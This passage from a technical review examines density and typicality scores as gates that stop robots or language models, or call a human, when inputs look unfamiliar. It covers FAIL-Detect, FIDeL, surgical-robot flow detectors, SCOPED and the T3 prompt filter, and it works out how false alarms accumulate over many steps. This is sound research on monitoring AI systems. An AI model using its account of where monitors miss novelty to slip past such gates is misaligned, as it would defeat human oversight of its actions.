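where $s(z)$ is the gradient of the log-density at the vector $z$, after adding a little noise. A standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions has $s(z)=-z$, so $T(z)=\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. This is about 1 on the thin shell where samples fall and 0 at the centre. $T$ therefore works as a typicality test, but it uses the slope and curvature of the density instead of its height. ReSCOPED flags an input when its value of $T$ is rare among familiar data.

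With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, ReSCOPED scored 0.943 using features from the large version of DINOv3. This was close to the scores of encoders that other researchers had fine-tuned with labels. Schirrmeister and colleagues' likelihood ratio on pixels had scored 0.528 on the same pair.

With weaker encoders, which detector did better depended on the data set. With BERT, an older language model, ReSCOPED did better on one text benchmark and the Gaussian on another. As the encoders grew, both detectors improved and the gap between them almost vanished, both for DINOv3 on images and for the language model Qwen3 on text. Barkley and colleagues chose ReSCOPED's noise level by testing it on SVHN against CelebA, two sets that also appear in their image benchmark. They kept that level for every other task and report that a broad range of levels works about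 equally well.

### The price of leaving the raw input

An encoder discards information that no score computed from its output can recover. Two inputs with the same feature vector get the same score, however different they look. The best possible test on the features cannot beat the best possible test on the original inputs, but features help in practice because nobody has the latter.

The EEG benchmark shows the loss directly. Distance in classifier features detected a weakening of all frequencies above 30 Hz no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.506, while SITN detected the same change from the raw signal at 0.986. The classifier had learnt to tell normal from abnormal recordings, and its features apparently carry little information about those frequencies. The pathology test is probably another example, since training an encoder on ordinary photographs does little to make it preserve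 what distinguishes a tumour.

How much this matters for a gate depends on which network supplies the features. If the robot's controller acts on the same feature vector that the gate scores, discarded information cannot change the command. Bomatter and Gouk found that, on their second collection, weakening the high frequencies harmed the classifier's accuracy less than some other changes did. But the command can still be wrong. If the features don't record that a floor is wet, the controller will drive as if it were dry, and the gate will not detect anything unusual. Choi and colleagues' imaginary classifier, which uses only the first pixel, is the extreme case. If the gate uses a separate encoder, the controller may also react to information that the gate's encoder has removed.

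### Whether feature densities still need correcting

Learned features reduce the likelihood paradox but don't eliminate it. When Bomatter and Gouk weakened the frequencies below 8 Hz, the altered recordings moved closer to the familiar classes in feature space, with an AUROC of 0.285 on one collection and 0.153 on the other. With Ding and colleagues' MAE encoder, the diffusion likelihood scored 0.414 on nature photographs, which is below chance, and both competing methods also scored below chance. A score that flags only low density will miss such inputs, as it missed house numbers.

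None of these studies compares all four corrections with plain likelihood on the same features, so how much each would add is unknown. There is partial evidence on two of them. ReSCOPED, a kind of typicality test, gained little over a simple distance once the encoders were large. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Ahmadian and colleagues that uses likelihood ratios in feature space. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Järve and colleagues compare with their own method, also amounts to a ratio between two Gaussian models. It scored 0.826 on the near sets for ImageNet-200, far above the uncorrected diffusion likelihood, but it also used class labels.

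The feature studies by Ding and colleagues and by Järve and colleagues test neither WAIC nor the complexity score on features. An ensemble of density models on a single encoder could show where the density estimate is uncertain, but none of its members could use information the encoder had discarded. The complexity score has no obvious equivalent for features, because PNG and FLIF compress images, not feature vectors. One could still subtract the file size of the original image, but that would help only if the feature density were also higher for simple images. One could check this for a given encoder by measuring the correlation between feature density and file size, using only familiar data.

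## Density scores as a trigger for stopping an agent or calling a human

AUROC measures how often a score ranks an unfamiliar input as more novel than a familiar one. A gate has to check every step an agent takes, perhaps ten a second, and a single false alarm is enough to interrupt a run. A score with a high AUROC on a benchmark can therefore be far too weak for a gate.

### From benchmark scores to interrupted runs

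The calculations in this subsection and the next are illustrations, not published results. They assume that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions of equal width. Under that assumption, an AUROC of 0.93, which both the likelihood ratio and the complexity score reached on house numbers with PixelCNN++, means the two average scores are 2.09 standard deviations apart. A 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the familiar average. This threshold is above the average score of unfamiliar inputs, so the gate detects only 41% of unfamiliar inputs.

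Suppose that a run lasts 200 steps and that the scores at different steps are independent. A normal run finishes without an alarm with probability $0.99^{200}$, or 13%, so the gate interrupts 87% of normal runs. To interrupt only 5% of them, the false-alarm rate $\alpha$ at each step has to satisfy

$$1-(1-\alpha)^{200}=0.05,$$

which gives about one false alarm in 3,900 steps. The threshold rises to 3.47 standard deviations, and detection falls to 8% per step.

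| AUROC | Detection per step at 1% false alarms | Detection per step if 5% of normal runs are interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.93 | 41% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 43% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 81% |

The first row roughly matches the performance of Schirrmeister and colleagues' likelihood ratio on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of object. Detecting 95% of unfamiliar inputs at each step, with the same limit on interruptions, would require an AUROC above 0.9998.

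Interrupting even 5% of familiar runs may be too much when real trouble is rare. If one run in 100 contains something unfamiliar and the gate always catches it, about five out of six stops are still needless. A human who answers those calls may soon start to dismiss them.

### Correlated frames and lasting novelty

Real scores are not independent. Successive camera frames show nearly the same scene, so if one familiar frame gets a high score, the next probably will too. In the extreme case, the random part of the score stays the same throughout a run, for instance because it depends on that day's lighting, and the 200 steps amount to a single test. A threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate then interrupts only 1% of normal runs, and a threshold that interrupts 5% of normal runs detects 67% of unfamiliar inputs.

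Novelty can also last for many frames, as when frost forms on a lens, and each frame gives the gate another chance to detect it. If the scores are independent, an 8% chance of detection per step adds up to 58% after 10 steps and 95% after 35. At ten steps a second, a robot moving at one metre per second would travel 3.5 metres in those 35 steps. If a person crosses the camera's view for only three frames, the gate detects them 23% of the time. If the scores are fully correlated, waiting doesn't help, and the gate misses a third of unfamiliar runs however long they last. Averaging scores over several frames has the same limit, as the typicality test did with batches.

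Someone building a gate can record the highest score in each of many normal runs and set the threshold from those maxima. This directly controls the share of normal runs that the gate interrupts, so they don't need to know how correlated the scores are.

### Early work on keeping robots in familiar conditions

Apparently no one has published a test in which any of the four corrections decides whether an agent may act. The closest work proposes routing questions between language models by the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base model, but does not test the routing. The experiments on robots and language models use related scores instead.

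Roboticists took an early interest in this research. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) cites both Glow and the ensembles of Choi and colleagues.

*Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) addresses a weakness of any gate that scores only the current input. A cart rolling fast towards an unfamiliar area may still be in a familiar place when it is already too late to brake. Stopping can also create novelty, since a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride will fall over. The paper combines a density model with a Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a controller stabilises a system. The combined function accounts for where the system's dynamics will carry it. Engineers can use it to design controllers that provably keep the system in-distribution, where using a density model directly would fail. But engineers have to learn this function from data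 too, so it may also be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and the paper analyses this problem theoretically.

### FAIL-Detect

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of a density score as a robot alarm, using robot arms that learn by imitating human demonstrations. The system it presents, FAIL-Detect, computes a score at each planning step and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. It uses only successful runs to train the score and set the threshold.

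Four of the tasks were simulated: placing a square nut on a rod, moving a can between bins, assembling a frame, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through the run. On real hardware, a pair of arms folded a red towel or cleaned up a spill. The unfamiliar version of the folding task began with the red towel crumpled beside a blue spatula, and the unfamiliar version of the spill task used a green towel instead of the usual white or grey one. In another folding test, a person pulled the towel away after the first fold.

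#### The scores

Two of the scores come from the same continuous normalizing flow. The flow doesn't model pixels. Its input is an observation $O$ made up of image features and the robot's joint and gripper state, with 274 to 548 numbers in simulation and several thousand on hardware. During training, the network receives a mixture of an observation and a random noise vector $Z$, and it learns to predict the difference between them:

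$$f_\theta\big(O+s(Z-O),\,s\big)\approx Z-O,\qquad 0\le s\le 1.$$

The first score, lopO, is the full log-density of the observation, including the volume term, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. The second score, logpZO, leaves out that volume term and uses only the squared length of the noise vector. The paper's appendix obtains this vector in a single step:

$$\hat Z=O+f_\theta(O,0),\qquad \text{score}=\lVert\hat Z\rVert^2.$$

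Xu and colleagues argue that a familiar observation should give a vector that resembles Gaussian noise, so a very long vector indicates an improbable observation.

The single step doesn't quite fit this interpretation. At $s=0$ the network's only input is $O$, which carries no information about $Z$ because standard training draws $Z$ independently of $O$. The prediction with the lowest squared error is therefore $-O$, the average of $Z-O$, so a perfectly trained network would give $\hat Z=0$ for every familiar observation. The score would then measure how far the network's output is from $-O$. This error should be small on observations like the training data and may be large on others. Following the flow all the way, as the paper's main text describes, would produce a proper noise vector.

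On this reading, logpZO resembles one of its rivals, random network distillation (RND). RND trains one network on successful runs to copy the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network, and treats a poor copy as a sign of novelty. Another rival, STAC, generates 256 possible action plans at each step and checks whether they agree with those from the previous step. A third, PCA-kmeans, measures the distance from an observation to the nearest of 64 clusters of training observations. Xu and colleagues also tested the smoothness of the planned movement and three other learned scores.

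#### Thresholds that change during the task

A score may rise every time the gripper closes, even in successful runs. FAIL-Detect therefore uses a different threshold at each step, and sets them as follows:

1. Split the successful runs into two groups.
2. For each time step $t$, compute the average score $\mu_t$ in the first group.
3. For each run in the second group, find the largest rise above $\mu_t$ at any point in the run, relative to a width $w_t$ set from the first group. (The paper prints this subtraction the other way round, presumably by mistake.)
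4. Take the 95th percentile $h$ of these rises.
5. Raise an alarm if the score at step $t$ exceeds $\mu_t+h\,w_t$.

This is a form of conformal prediction, which turns past scores into an error guarantee without assuming a particular distribution. Step 3 uses the largest rise in each run, so the 5% limit applies to whole runs rather than individual steps. This avoids the 87% problem if new successful runs resemble the calibration runs.

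A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 runs in the second group, because with $n$ runs the strictest finite threshold is the largest value among them, and a new run exceeds it with probability $1/(n+1)$. The hardware tests had between 12 and 23 runs in this group. With 12, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 7.7%.

#### Accuracy and detection time

Xu and colleagues mainly report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Picking the best score for each setting after seeing the results gave an average of about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. Someone who had to choose one score in advance would do somewhat worse. If false alarms had stayed at the intended 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean detecting only 57% of failures.

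LogpZO was the most consistent score. Across 16 simulated comparisons, it ranked in the top three 11 times and first nine or ten times (the paper gives both numbers). RND ranked in the top three ten times and first twice, while STAC ranked first four times. Across 12 hardware comparisons, logpZO ranked first seven times.

logpZO was also fast, taking about 0.04 seconds to score one step, against 1.45 seconds for STAC. It was among the three quickest methods to raise an alarm in seven of eight simulated settings. STAC usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished, which is too late to be useful for stopping a robot. However, the paper measures detection time from the start of the run, so an alarm raised before anything has gone wrong would count as a very fast detection.

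Changing the threshold during the task accounts for part of the speed. When STAC used time-varying thresholds on the nut task, it raised the alarm after 119 steps on average instead of 352. Its weighted accuracy, which gives more weight to the rarer outcome, doubled from 0.38 to 0.76. But on the hammer task with the raised camera, the same change lowered weighted accuracy from 0.72 to 0.46.

### Dropping part of the density

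*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) compares logpZO with lopO on two new sets of robot recordings. One set, BotFails, covers ten household and industrial tasks in which a person controls the robot, and the other shows a robot soldering autonomously. The table gives AUROCs for telling anomalous frames from normal ones.

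| Score | BotFails | Soldering |
|---|---|---|
| Full density (lopO) | 0.583 | 0.762 |
| Noise term only (logpZO) | 0.652 | 0.826 |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 0.499 | 0.811 |
| Distance from demonstrations (FIDeL) | 0.705 | 0.867 |

Dropping the volume term raised the AUROC by more than 0.06 on both sets. The volume term may have been misleading, as it was for Glow on house numbers, or its estimate may only have been noisy. Järve and colleagues' results with diffusion models don't suggest a general rule, since the noise term alone did better than the full likelihood on some familiar sets and worse on CIFAR-100.

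FIDeL, Rolland and colleagues' own detector, passes each frame through a pretrained vision network, divides the result into patches, and compares them with the average and spread of the same features at each moment of the demonstrations. It matches each frame to the most similar moment, so the robot can work faster or slower than the person did. Its basic distance scales every feature by its spread. The logarithm of a Gaussian density contains the same scaled distance plus a volume term that depends on the size of the spread, and FIDeL also drops that term.

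These scores flag only large distances, so none of them is a typicality test. If a flow mapped a very plain observation close to the centre of the noise, the observation would get a low logpZO score and the gate would let it through.

An AUROC of 0.652 is also low for deciding when to stop an agent or call a human. Under the earlier assumptions, a detector with this score would catch about 4% of anomalous frames at a 1% false-alarm rate.

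### Scoring a change instead of a frame

Some faults never produce an unusual image. If a camera freezes on a familiar scene, every frame it sends looks normal, so no density over single frames can detect the fault. The temperature sensor that sticks near its usual reading poses the same problem.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, therefore model how the view should change. Their flow takes four recent frames and the four commands that follow them, and represents the distribution of the camera view after those commands. The detector scores the actual view by running the flow backwards from it and taking the squared length of the resulting noise vector. This score is close to logpZO, except that the density is conditional on the recent frames and commands.

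They tested the detector on two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two tasks with a real surgical robot (pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a tube). The test set had 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. Of the failures, 90 occurred naturally, and the researchers caused the rest, for example by making the gripper open or adding drops of blood to the image. The table gives results for the camera on the robot's wrist, with a separate fixed threshold for each task.

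| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional flow score | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Same score without the commands | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| logpZO | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| RND | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Error of one predicted view | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Spread of 16 predicted views | 4.1% | 0.0% |

These rates already apply to whole runs, so they need no conversion. A failure counts as detected only if the detector raises an alarm after the failure begins. The average delay was 0.98 seconds. The method in the last row, like WAIC's variance term, measures uncertainty without checking the observed view, and it detected almost nothing.

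LogpZO detected every case of blood on the lens, which makes each frame look strange. It detected one of ten frozen cameras, while the conditional score detected nine. Huang and colleagues note that a dedicated check might be enough for such a simple fault. When the researchers made the grasped ring drift sideways, the conditional score detected all 20 cases and logpZO detected none.

Conditioning on recent frames can also hide novelty that was present from the start. With a fixed camera and an unfamiliar starting position for the needle, the conditional score detected only three of 20 failures, while logpZO detected 19. Huang and colleagues suggest that the history was already abnormal, so the next view followed from it as usual. Raising an alarm when either score exceeded its threshold increased overall detection with the fixed camera from 46.2% to 64.1%. The combined rule caused no false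 alarms, but the test covered only moments that both detectors could score. logpZO alone had raised two false alarms with that camera, which must have come at other moments.

The false-alarm figures rest on little data. Each threshold is the highest score from 19 successful runs. Over many such calibrations, the false-alarm rate would average 5%, but any one calibration has a 13.5% chance of a true rate above 10%. Some of this variation appeared when the researchers retrained the detector from four random starting points, which gave an average rate of 4.7% with a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

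Natural failures were harder to detect than failures the researchers caused (87.8% versus 98.7%). A test that relies on staged failures may therefore overstate how well a gate will work.

### Typicality in simulated bodies

*SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) introduced the typicality score that ReSCOPED later applied to learned features. The score is about 1 for typical inputs. Barkley and colleagues first tried it on a simulated humanoid, with one control policy that had learned to stand and another that had learned to walk. Both policies used the same body and physics. They recorded each policy's transitions (observation, action, next observation and reward) and trained a diffusion model on each set.

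The raw score separated the two tasks easily. It stayed close to 1 on the model's own task and was higher and much more scattered on the other. But its usual values vary between data sets, models and noise levels, so Barkley and colleagues consider a fixed threshold unreliable. As in ReSCOPED, they instead flag scores that are rare among familiar data. The novelty score is $-\log h(T)$, where $h$ is a smoothed density fitted to the values of $T$ on those data.

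The calibrated score separated all the tested pairs perfectly on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated tasks that includes the humanoid. On D4RL, a second collection, it did nearly as well on most pairs with a hopping robot and a two-legged walker, but four-legged "ant" robots of different skill levels were harder to tell apart. Training on the most varied recordings, with data from every stage of learning, usually made the detector worse, so collecting more varied data may not be enough to prevent needless alarms.

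The tests used recorded data, and the detector never stopped an agent. Each transition includes the next observation, so a gate could score it only after the agent had acted. Each transition also includes the reward, which a deployed robot usually doesn't receive and which may help reveal the task. The paper compares SCOPED with the four corrections only on images.

### Novelty that does no harm

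A gate can fail by missing an unfamiliar input that leads to a failure, as logpZO did with the drifting ring, or by correctly detecting novelty and stopping an agent that would have succeeded. A better novelty score fixes only the first problem and may make the second worse.

For example, *SCOPED* perfectly distinguished Control Suite policies that were trained for the same task and differed only in their random starting point. That is impressive detection, but a gate built this way would stop a robot after routine retraining, even if the new policy did the job equally well.

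FAIL-Detect had the same trouble on hardware. When Xu and colleagues set the thresholds on runs in familiar conditions and then changed the starting conditions, most scores became less accurate, and in some cases they flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. With the new green towel, one type of policy still cleaned up the spill 76% of the time and another 52%. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Setting the thresholds on successful runs with the new towel reduced the problem, but that requires someone to know about the change in advance and to let the robot practise with it without an alarm.

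Rolland and colleagues measured how harmless anomalies in their recordings, such as a person walking past in the background or loose screws on the workbench, affect FIDeL. In the soldering task, the share of normal frames that FIDeL correctly passed fell by 23 percentage points when frames with such anomalies were counted as normal. To address this, they use a second stage when the novelty score exceeds its threshold. A vision-language model receives the current image, a matching image from a demonstration, a map of the suspicious areas and a description of the task, then classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a threat to the task.

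With this filter, the system detected 85.8% of failure frames but also flagged 25.2% of the frames in which nothing was seriously wrong. The filter also dismissed a few real failures. Because it runs only after an alarm, it can reduce needless stops but cannot recover failures that the novelty score missed.

### A typicality gate for language models

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) gates a language model by typicality with a system called T3. T3 learns what safe text looks like and blocks prompts or answers that differ from it, without training on harmful examples or using the language model's likelihood. Three separate networks turn each text into a vector, and T3 computes four measures of how the vector's neighbourhood overlaps with about 40,000 ordinary requests. It then fits a simple density model, or a boundary around the safe examples, to those measures.

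Two of the four measures depend on distances between the texts being tested, so a prompt's score can change with the other prompts in its batch. This is a drawback for a gate that should evaluate each request on its own.

The table shows the share of safe prompts that T3 wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the harmful ones. For each benchmark, the table compares the better of T3's two versions with the best other system in the same test.

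| Harmful text | T3 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 15.8% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest (requests that are hard to classify) | 81.4% | 73.8% |

The paper's headline improvement on OffensEval, a 37-fold reduction, compares T3 with a method at 75.2%, although another method in the same table reached 51.7%. T3 still did far better than both on that benchmark, but it did worse than at least one other method on three of these six benchmarks.

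The strongest results may come partly from differences in style. The safe examples are requests to an assistant, while the offensive ones are mostly social media posts, so a detector could do well by flagging any text that doesn't read like a request. It would then also block a friendly post. When Ganguly and colleagues drew both classes from the same source, a set of preferred and rejected assistant replies, every method performed at about chance. They attribute this to toxic material among the preferred replies and conclude that T3 depends on careful selection of the safe examples. T3 did well on one attack that disguises harmful requests as questions from a student, wrongly flagging only 4.4% of safe prompts.

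OR-Bench, a set of acceptable prompts that look suspicious, is the most relevant test for harmless novelty. T3's false-alarm rate on it was 22.2%, compared with 14.8% for LlamaGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful text.

Ganguly and colleagues also built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, so that it can stop an answer partway through. Checking every 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) slowed generation by 1.5% with 500 prompts and 6% with 5,000. They don't report how often T3 stopped the right answers in this test. Repeated checks bring back the problem of accumulating false alarms. An answer of 1,000 tokens gets 50 checks, and if each had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, T3 would cut off 64% of safe answers. The real share should be lower because the checks examine overlapping text, but setting the threshold on whole answers would still be safer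 than setting it on single prompts.
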